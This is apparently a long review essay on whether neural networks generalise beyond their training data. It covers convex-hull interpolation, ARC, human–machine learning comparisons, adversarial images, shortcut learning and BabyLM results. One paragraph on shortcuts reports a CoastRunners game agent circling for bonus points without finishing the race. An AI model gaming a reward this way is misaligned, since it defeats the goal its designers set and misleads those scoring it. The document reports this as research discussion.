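No program can compute the complexity H of every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. But that program would be only a few thousand bits long, so the complexity of the string it printed could not be above a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. Compression programs give upper limits on H, but the formula also needs the shortest possible solution to each task, which nobody knows for any interesting task.

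Chollet offers the formula as a way of thinking about what to measure, and he lists the lack of a measure of generalisation difficulty among ARC's weaknesses. An ARC score is the share of tasks solved, with no adjustment for priors or experience. The test limits the examples within each task but not what a system learned beforehand, so a system trained on most of the internet and one trained on no text get the same score for the same answers. The score also doesn't reflect how much computing a system uses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Even a computable version of the formula would miss some of that difference, because Chollet counted only information and named computing, time, energy and risk as kinds of efficiency he left out.

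### What it means to lie between the examples

The other dispute of these years was over the claim that deep networks only interpolate. In October 2021, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun disputed this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, arguing that interpolation almost never happens on realistic data. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, where his co-authors also worked.

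Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation using the convex hull of the training data. They say that a system interpolates when a new input is inside or on the hull, and extrapolates when the input is outside. For points on a flat board, the convex hull is everything inside a rubber band stretched around nails placed at the points. In any number of dimensions, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

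In many dimensions, nearly all new points fall outside the hull of the training data. If 99 training points and one new point are drawn at random from the same source, the new point has a 2% chance of being the highest or lowest of the hundred on any single measurement. With 100 independent measurements, the chance that it is never an extreme is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and a point that is extreme on any of them lies outside the hull. More training data makes such extremes less likely, but falling inside the hull is a much stricter condition, because the new point must also not be extreme along any slanted direction that mixes several measurements. For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, the training set has to exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d points before new ones usually fall inside. At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion, though this figure is only a guide because the result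 is exact only as d grows without limit.

The researchers then checked real images. They took an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet, whose last hidden layer describes each image with 512 numbers, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
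|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, small colour photographs | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 numbers, or with raw pixels, practically nothing would be inside the hull. Since these networks classify new images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that they routinely extrapolate successfully, and that being inside or outside the hull is no guide to performance. Their test of the same network with random, untrained weights supports the second conclusion especially well. The shares inside the hull for ImageNet were 91%, 30% and 3%, almost the same as after training, so they did not reflect what the network had learned about photographs.

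This geometric point was not new. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had noted that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation in this sense, and traced the point to a 2009 textbook. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had observed that once the dimensions outnumber the data points, new points almost never fall inside the hull, which makes it useless as a test.

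### Interpolation on a manifold

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* appeared online on 18 October 2021. The second edition of Chollet's textbook, published that autumn, does not mention the paper and uses a different idea of interpolation. In the fifth chapter, *Fundamentals of machine learning*, Chollet says that a network interpolates along its learned approximation of the manifold on which the data lie. Any two handwritten digits are connected by a path of intermediate images that all look like digits, and the network can handle a new digit because that digit lies near others on the manifold. The convex hull, by contrast, consists of weighted averages, such as the smudge produced by averaging two digits.

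A circle shows how much the two ideas differ. Suppose the training points lie on a circle of radius 1, one every 10 degrees, and a new point lies on the circle at 45 degrees. The hull is a 36-sided polygon, and its side between 40 and 50 degrees crosses the 45-degree line 0.996 from the centre, just inside the circle. The new point is outside the hull, so by the 2021 definition any prediction about it is extrapolation. It is also halfway between two training points along the circle, so anyone who followed the curve would call the prediction interpolation. Adding a million more training points on the circle would make the prediction almost certain to be accurate, but the new point would still lie outside the hull.

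Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the appeal to manifolds. They showed with simulated data that, even on a one-dimensional curved manifold, the number of points needed to enclose new samples in their convex hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the flat space around the manifold. The result is correct, and a circle is the simplest example, but Chollet's version of the argument doesn't use the hull.

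Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to settle the matter by measurement. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 whose last hidden layer had 128 units, then trained an autoencoder to compress those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstruct them. If the original network could still classify images from the reconstructed numbers, the compressed version had kept the information needed for classification. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four were. In that smaller space, most test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

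A critic could object that any data compressed to four dimensions will fall inside the hull, since the table above shows 90% or more at ten dimensions even for random numbers. But Bonnasse-Gahot checked that his compression preserved the classifications. He also measured how close each test image was to the training images, which avoids the problem. This closeness predicted accuracy better than whether the image fell inside the hull, and the effect was stronger in the better networks. We would expect this if networks generalise locally. It is the nearest thing to a direct test of Chollet's claim from these years, but it covers only small networks and two simple collections of images.

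*Over-parameterization* (2022) took a middle position. It found that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but that new images are not far outside the hull.

### What became of the 2017 claim

Both sides accepted the facts about hulls, as Bonnasse-Gahot said. The measurements showed that hull membership doesn't explain why networks succeed or fail, which removes the crudest form of the charge that they "only interpolate". They did not show that networks can handle images far from their training data, because every test image came from the same collections as the training images. The dispute was always about the difference between another cow on an Alpine pasture and a cow on a beach, both of which would be outside the hull.

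Chollet's emphasis shifted between the editions. In 2017 he wrote that even slight differences were enough to break a network's mapping, a claim that the everyday success of image classifiers had already made hard to defend literally. The second edition explains that success by saying that generalisation comes more from the structure of natural data than from any property of the network. It treats interpolation as a real source of generalisation, useful for perception and intuition, while reasoning needs something else. Chollet still tells readers never to expect a deep learning model to do "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples".

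The revision made the claim more plausible and harder to test. If a network succeeds on a surprising input, a defender can say that the input must have been on the learned manifold, and if it fails, that the input was off it. To avoid this circularity, someone has to say how far an input is from the training data before seeing the network's answer. Bonnasse-Gahot could do that for digits and small photographs. Lake and Baroni could do it for SCAN, because they had written the language and knew exactly which combinations were in the training data. Nobody can do it for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The claim became even harder to test in the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), where Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs between which it can interpolate. It is hard to think of a correct answer that this description would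 rule out.

One part of the claim can still be proved wrong. In the same chapter, Chollet says that a network whose weights no longer change cannot, on its own, put together a new program for a situation with no direct equivalent in its training data. Puzzles whose rules were invented after training can test that, provided the network answers without an outside search program. Even then, a success may have two explanations, as it did when OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, got the first high score on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. Chollet also made a bolder claim in that chapter that is easier to check. He printed a single grid puzzle and wrote that no leading language model of the day could solve it, even after training on the entire internet.

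## 2018 to 2023: is the comparison with people fair?

Chollet's formula divides by a system's prior knowledge and by its experience. Critics who compared networks with people rarely measured either quantity for the people. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, thought this omission had skewed the dispute. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he answered four common charges against deep learning: that it needs too much data, that adversarial examples discredit it, that nobody can interpret it, and that networks trained by reward exploit the scoring without solving the problem. He took these charges largely from Lake and colleagues and from Marcus.

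He blames a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds by a human standard while holding an inflated idea of how people perform. In his examples from animal psychology, researchers tested children on the lap of someone they knew and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and this inflated idea made it easy to overlook the difference in conditions.

In defending neural networks, Buckner set aside whether they can form new combinations of familiar parts, transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, or tell causes from correlations, calling these open empirical questions. He also left out language. His reply therefore bears on Chollet's claims about data and adversarial images, but hardly at all on extreme generalisation.

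### Counting a person's examples

ImageNet has 14 million hand-labelled photographs. AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 recorded expert games and then played more than 100 million against versions of itself. Buckner estimates that Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, cannot have played more than 50,000 games in his life.

Buckner accepts the totals given for machines but disputes how critics count training examples for people. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and recordings from rats show their brains running through routes the animals have never taken. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of training examples, rather than the one that common sense suggests.

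The correction is reasonable, but it has to apply to both people and networks. Engineers usually train a network on the same photographs dozens of times, often cropping or mirroring them at random, so by the same rule ImageNet's 14 million pictures become hundreds of millions. A learner also finds out less about toys in general from seven thousand views of one toy than from views of seven thousand toys. To match AlphaGo's total, Lee would have had to replay every Go game of his life 2,000 times in his head, and he would still have seen only 50,000 different games.

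Buckner has a better case on learning from a single example. The adults who recognised a new letter after one drawing had been reading and writing letters for years. Bayesian Program Learning, the model that matched them, got much of its knowledge from its designers. Buckner says that learning from one example cannot fairly count against networks until someone finds out how much practice an adult needs to do it. This is an argument about the burden of proof, and the comparison might still favour people once someone has measured that practice.

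### What evolution supplies

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought that children and networks learn differently, however one counts the examples each receives. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask roughly one question a second for months to get as many labels, and nobody labels most of what a child sees.

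Zador also doubts that a cleverer way of learning from unlabelled experience would be enough, because other animals have even less time to learn. A colt walks within hours and a spider hunts from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring laid down by the genome, and that this wiring lets animals learn the rest quickly.

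The genome cannot list that wiring connection by connection. It has about three billion letters, which hold at most 750 megabytes. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording which of its 86 billion neurons each one targets would take about 600,000 times that capacity. The genome must therefore encode compact rules for wiring a brain, a limit Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

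Buckner argues from the same limit that if the genome has room only for general rules, it cannot contain anything as specific as knowledge of pen strokes, and its rules probably resemble the general assumptions that engineers already build into networks. Zador, by contrast, thinks those rules account for most of the ability that networks lack. The size of the genome does not settle the disagreement, since a short set of rules can produce elaborate results, as the burrows of deer mice show.

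Alex Hernández-García's *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) questions the premise that people learn with little or no supervision. He argues that supervision occurs in nature in many forms. A toddler who knocks over a cup while reaching for it, for example, receives an error signal without being told anything. Hernández-García also argues that no system generalises without either supervision or built-in assumptions, and that terms such as "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" are more like brand names than names for distinct kinds of learning.

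Zador's arithmetic is sound if supervision means labels from another person. If it means any signal that corrects the learner, a child gets it all day, but then the word covers almost every kind of learning and no longer distinguishes children from networks. Both accounts imply that comparing an adult with an untrained network ignores the learning that happened earlier, in the adult's childhood or in evolution.

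### A video game with the clues removed

Lake and colleagues had conjectured that people learn video games so fast because of prior knowledge, but had not tested what happens without it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did so in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the screen to hide particular clues while keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal.

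| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, for example ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
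| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

The general expectations mattered most. Players did worse without the idea that distinct things are worth investigating than without the knowledge that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire these expectations in roughly the order of their importance, starting with a primitive notion of objects and learning to recognise particular ones quickly only at 18 to 24 months. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Because so many gave up, the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

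To check whether the redrawn screens were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning program similarly altered versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

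The small-game experiment is the best evidence in the debate that people's learning speed depends on what they already know. In a simple version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the meaningful pictures removed, while the program needed about four million either way. Removing the pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, so some of the remaining gap also comes from prior knowledge, but the experiment can't show how much.

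Prior knowledge can also be a disadvantage. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found rewards hidden elsewhere.

### Can adversarial images fool people?

Goodfellow and colleagues compared a network's apparent skill to a Potemkin village, a false front, because it holds up only on the usual kinds of input. Buckner replied, citing experiments with people, that networks' errors may be more like human errors than they look.

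Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave ten image networks an extra first layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. They altered photographs to make the networks confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to classify it. For comparison, they turned some alterations upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of distortion the same but removed its effect on the networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the true alteration than with the upside-down one.

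In a second test, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the alterations had done more than make the picture less clear.

The ten networks classified none of the altered images correctly, whereas human accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points, and people with unlimited time generally saw what was really there. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an effect on people even with no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the version that networks rated more cat-like roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance,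 with changes of only 2 to 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. People and networks are apparently sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but these patterns can completely change a network's answer while only slightly influencing a person's guess.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Other attacks use meaningless-looking patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 such patterns and asked them to guess which of two labels a network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants agreed with the network at rates above chance.

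The last figure overstates how closely people agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant matched the network on only about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance. The original analysis had counted anyone who matched it at least twice in 48 tries as agreeing. By that method, 45% of blindfolded participants would also have counted as agreeing.

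Dujmović and colleagues then gave people more plausible wrong answers. For a picture of a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled a volcano, people had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can contain an orange curve. Across ten such images, agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, while the network had been more than 99% confident with a thousand labels to choose from. With another set of noise-like images that Dujmović and colleagues generated, people did no better than chance. People can often see which feature the network responded to, but they don't find it sufficient to identify the object.

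Buckner explains these errors by distinguishing between looking like a duck, as an inkblot may, and looking as if it is a duck. People can tell the two apart, but a standard classifier has to label every image, as with the kitten that the kitchen robot classified as a cup, so its answer may be a sensible judgement of resemblance. This is a good defence of the network that gave the label "volcano", but it does not explain the panda error, because "panda" was on the list of labels and the network had chosen it until the picture changed imperceptibly.

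For such cases Buckner has another argument, based on work by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that networks trained only on adversarial images could classify ordinary photographs well. When they removed the fragile features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. The features are therefore informative about real pictures, and Buckner asks why ignoring them should count as more intelligent. His companion paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), discusses this question at length.

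He is right that the networks have not picked up meaningless noise. The features are informative about photographs from the same source, but anyone who can edit the pixels can change the features without changing the animal. A system that depends on them will do well on a standard test and fail when the features no longer match the animal, as Chollet said of networks in general.

### Capacity and behaviour

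In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed rules for deciding when a strange error reveals a real difference between people and machines. He starts from a distinction in linguistics between what a system knows and what it manages to show. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported, so they probably drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

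He recommends giving machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with the blurring layer, and giving people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels. He also recommends sometimes giving each the version of a task that suits it. For example, people can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks to a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks had seemed to decline gradually, but they had been tested on patches chosen to suit people. When researchers chose patches to suit the networks, the networks failed just as abruptly.

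Training conditions can also hide an ability. When shown a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, most image networks labelled it "elephant", while people labelled it "cat". After training on pictures with scrambled textures, where only shape was a reliable guide, networks also labelled it "cat".

Firestone also found a difference between people and networks that his rules did not explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes in a drawing were the same. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on sameness. People found the task trivial, and it had only two answers and required no unusual eyesight, so the result counts against those networks in a way that the volcano example does not.

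### Shortcuts in networks, rats and students

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many of these failures together as shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer. The network learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to random guessing.

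A medical example shows why such a rule can pass unnoticed. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose 80% of the scans at one hospital show pneumonia and 10% at another, with equal numbers from each. A program that always answers yes for the first hospital and no for the second is right 85% of the time, though it uses no information about the lungs.

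Animals and people take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, until the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint. Similarly, a student who learns a chapter by rote may beat a more thoughtful one in a multiple-choice exam. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that experimenters must test a rat or a network under changed conditions to find out what it has learned. They also warn that collecting far more data does not remove shortcuts, since large datasets have regularities of their own.

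Buckner makes a similar comparison when he answers the charge about rewards. A network in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses without finishing the race. Human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earns a few points. Nobody concludes that these players have misunderstood the game, and the remedy is to fix the scoring. The comparison is apt for the scoring, but the statue builder could stop and play the story if a friend asked, while the boat network would need retraining. Lake and colleagues made the same complaint about networks playing *Frostbite*.

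On the opacity of networks, Buckner points to experiments in which people choose one of several options and the experimenter secretly hands them another. Most people readily give reasons for the choice they did not make, which shows that people's accounts of their own decisions are a poor guide to the causes. This does not answer Camilleri and Prescott's concern about robots near staircases, which was that networks are hard for engineers to check.

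### Brains that interpolate too

The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein (2020) made a bolder argument in *Direct Fit to Nature*. They accept that networks interpolate and argue that brains do the same. Scientists like models with a few adjustable numbers that express a rule, such as the formula for a parabola. A network with millions of weights follows the shape of densely sampled data without learning such a rule, which Hasson and colleagues call a direct fit.

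They argue that a direct fit is all an animal usually needs. If its experience covers the range of situations it will meet, nearly every new situation lies between old ones. An animal that lived its whole life between −2 and 2 on the earlier parabola would gain nothing from knowing the formula. Evolution also works by blind fitting, keeping whatever happens to work. On this view, needing vast amounts of data is not a defect, because brains have trillions of adjustable connections and an unending stream of experience to fit them to.

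Later work with animals gives the idea some support. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concludes from simulations that direct fitting is a workable way to learn to see, and describes vision as gradually adapting to how views change over time in the newborn's surroundings.

Chollet would concede much of this for perception, which he also attributes to interpolation. He and Hasson's group disagree about how much of human thought interpolation leaves unexplained. Someone who answers "100" at x = 10 on the parabola has not interpolated between its sample points. A defender of direct fitting could count school algebra as part of the range she was trained on, but that reply is as hard to refute as Chollet's account of language models as stores of small programs. Hasson and colleagues treat direct fitting as the base from which deliberate reasoning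 must arise, and they leave open how.

### The machine still lacks what people inherit

Even if Zador is right about evolution and Buckner about the toy, a household robot still starts without the evolved inheritance and years of views that people have. Google's grasping arms still often failed after two months of practice, and finding that infants practise more than people had supposed does not make the arms more reliable. A fair comparison explains why the machine needs so much data, but does not reduce the amount it needs.

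The explanation matters for choosing a remedy. If people learn quickly mainly because of what they start with, engineers could give a network a better start, perhaps by training it first on a lot of other data, and keep gradient descent unchanged. If people also learn from each example in a better way, a better start will help less. Dubey and colleagues showed that the starting point accounts for a large part of the difference, but they could not show that it accounts for all of it, because they had no way to remove everything a player knew.

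A fair comparison must also avoid overrating machines. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that exams and intelligence tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI systems, which can memorise answers or exploit shortcuts on a scale no person could. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) recalls the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which follow a few simple rules but seem to an observer to show fear or love. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), which extends Buckner's worry to language models, warns against correcting one bias by entrenching the opposite one.

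A fair test would give a person and a network matching experience, then set both a task that is new to them. Buckner estimates that ten minutes of play provides tens of thousands of examples. If so, a network given an infant's experience should learn roughly what the infant learns, and such a test could check this. From 2022 researchers began to train networks on about as much data as a child receives.

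## 2022 to 2026: networks trained on a child's amount of data, or trained to compose

Frank (2023), a psychologist at Stanford University, made a rough estimate of children's language input in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. He compared it with the training data of large language models, which learn by predicting text. The people around a child produce about a million words a month in a talkative home and about 100,000 in a quiet one. Someone who reads two or three books a week takes in at least ten million more each year.

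| Learner | Calculation | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, quiet home | 60 months × 100,000 | 6 million |
| Five-year-old, talkative home | 60 months × 1 million | 60 million |
| Keen reader aged twenty | 240 months × 1 million, plus 15 years × 10 million | about 400 million |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | | 1 trillion |

GPT-3's total is about 8,000 times that of the child from the talkative home. Chinchilla's is about 170,000 times that of the child from the quiet home and 2,500 times that of the keen reader. Developers count tokens, which include punctuation and parts of words, but that makes little difference at this scale. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives a similar figure: a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is 1.1 trillion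 words.

Frank suggests three explanations for the gap, which could all be true. Evolution may have equipped children with innate knowledge, children see and touch what people talk about, and adults adjust their speech to the child and respond to what it does. He also warns that part of the gap may come from the tests, since psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help while developers give models hard reasoning problems. But even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, and Frank knew of no model trained on a human amount of text that could do anything similar.

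### A hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, fixes the number of training words and lets entrants change the network and the training method. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. The organisers rounded this up to a limit of 100 million. A second track allows ten million, roughly what a child hears in its first two to five years.

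The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A network gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table combines results from the first round with second-round results that Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*.

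| System | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, an ordinary next-word network | 10 million words | 63% |
| OPT | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81.2% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86.1% |
| Llama 2, a large model from Meta | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
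| Individual people | | about 89% |

On this test, ELC-BERT did better with ten million words than an ordinary network did with 100 million. With 100 million, it slightly beat Llama 2, which was trained on 20,000 times as much text. Llama 2 led by 84% to 78% on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, even though it had only examples in its input to work from, while the small networks received extra training on each test.

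Much of the gain seems to come from changing the training task. Most chatbots are first trained to predict the next word from the words before it. BERT-style networks such as ELC-BERT fill in blanks, with the words on both sides visible. One likely advantage is that the blanks can fall in different places on each pass, so the network gets new exercises from the same text. GPT-BERT does both. Its designers, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, shifted the blank-filling outputs by one position to line up with next-word predictions, so that a single network could train on both tasks together. A mixture of about one next-word exercise to seven blank-filling ones worked well. ELC-BERT also lets each layer use the outputs of all earlier layers instead of mainly the one just before it.

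Ideas taken from child development did worse. Many entrants tried curriculum learning, which presents simple text before complex text, but it rarely helped. Entries that added pictures did not beat the organisers' own systems in 2024 or 2025.

The 2024 result is less comparable to a child's learning than the word count suggests, for two reasons. First, the rules did not limit how many times a network could train on the same text, and entries that used more computation tended to score higher. Second, entrants could choose their own text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was child-directed speech. A third was educational web pages, and another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing generated by a large language model. GPT-BERT may therefore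 have picked up some of what that model had learned from its own enormous training set.

The organisers then capped total reading, including repeats, at 100 million words in the small track and a billion in the others, which usually allows ten passes through the training text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best new entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT, retrained under the cap as a baseline, reached 63.0. The winning entry was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with many words missing. A new track let a larger model act as teacher, but this did not produce a better result than training on plain text.

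For the fourth round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, dropped the separate picture and teacher tracks and added one that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. Progress on grammar seems to have slowed. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives leaderboard figures from July 2026 for the ten-million-word track, where the organisers' GPT-BERT scored 71.7% on BLiMP and the paper's own network scored 71.2% with fewer than half as many weights. The 2024 winner, which had the same basic design but no limit on rereading its training text, scored 81.2%. The 2024 and 2026 versions of GPT-BERT also differed in their training text and mixture of exercises, so the limit may explain only part of the drop.

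### What the small models did not learn

Hu and colleagues also gave the 2024 entries EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about physical and social situations on which guessing scores 50%. Most entries scored close to that, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported 59.5%, the highest score on the 100-million-word leaderboard at the time, so two years of new designs had added about one point. Either the training text does not contain this knowledge, or these networks learn grammar much more easily than facts.

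The small models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the input without any change to the weights. This is the closest thing language models have to learning the rules of a new board game. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the entries for this ability and concluded that there was too little training data for it to emerge reliably. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, well beyond ten passes through 100 million words.

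The grammar results also look weaker on the constructions that linguists care about most. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the "is" of the main clause, which is the second one, to the front, giving "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A learner who had heard only short sentences might conclude that the first "is" moves, giving "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Both rules fit "the boy is happy", just as many curves fit the parabola between −2 and 2. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

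Bazin and colleagues reviewed nine sets of experiments with small models. Networks trained on transcripts of family conversations did not adopt the correct rule. In another experiment, GPT-2, an early next-word model from OpenAI, scored 65% on a test of such constructions after training on ten million words. On questions, it stayed close to guessing with up to 50 million words. Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when several studies find that they handle syntax like adults. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has not refuted Chomsky's argument, but has not confirmed it either, since a better network might still succeed.

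Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, also found that models trained on child-sized data represent a variety of constructions (pairings of form and meaning), and that those that represent them better score higher on the BabyLM tests. But a model can match a child's score without learning as a child does. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* restricted GPT-2's design and data to simulate a child's limits, looked for the characteristic mistakes children make on the way to adult language, and found that the resulting language was not childlike.

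Replacing encyclopedia text with speech to children mostly makes no clear difference to networks, though it should if they learned in the same way as children. Bazin and colleagues point to an experiment in which GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either family conversation or Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score. However, *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that, in both English and French, child-directed speech improved grammatical judgements when a network learned one language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning.

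### Sixty-one hours with one child

Text leaves out what a child sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks by the people around him. The senior researcher, Brenden Lake, had doubted in 2016 that generic training could produce what children start with.

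The method assumes only that people often talk about what is in view. It works as follows:

1. A vision network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and a language network turns a remark into a list of the same length.
2. A similarity score compares the two lists. It is highest when they point in the same direction.
3. Training pairs each frame with the remark made at that moment, and with remarks from other moments.
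4. Gradient descent changes the weights so that the score of the real pair rises and the scores of the mismatched pairs fall.

Nobody tells the network which word goes with which object, and a remark may be about something out of view. But suppose a ball is visible half the time when someone says "ball", and one time in fifty otherwise. Over thousands of pairs of remarks and images, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to represent the word and the object with similar numbers.

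The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures and checking whether it scored the right picture highest. One set of pictures came from the child's own video and covered 22 concepts. The other covered 64 kinds of object, each photographed on a white background.

| System | Child's own surroundings | New objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Same network, remarks shuffled among the frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
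| Same network, untrained vision part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Network trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

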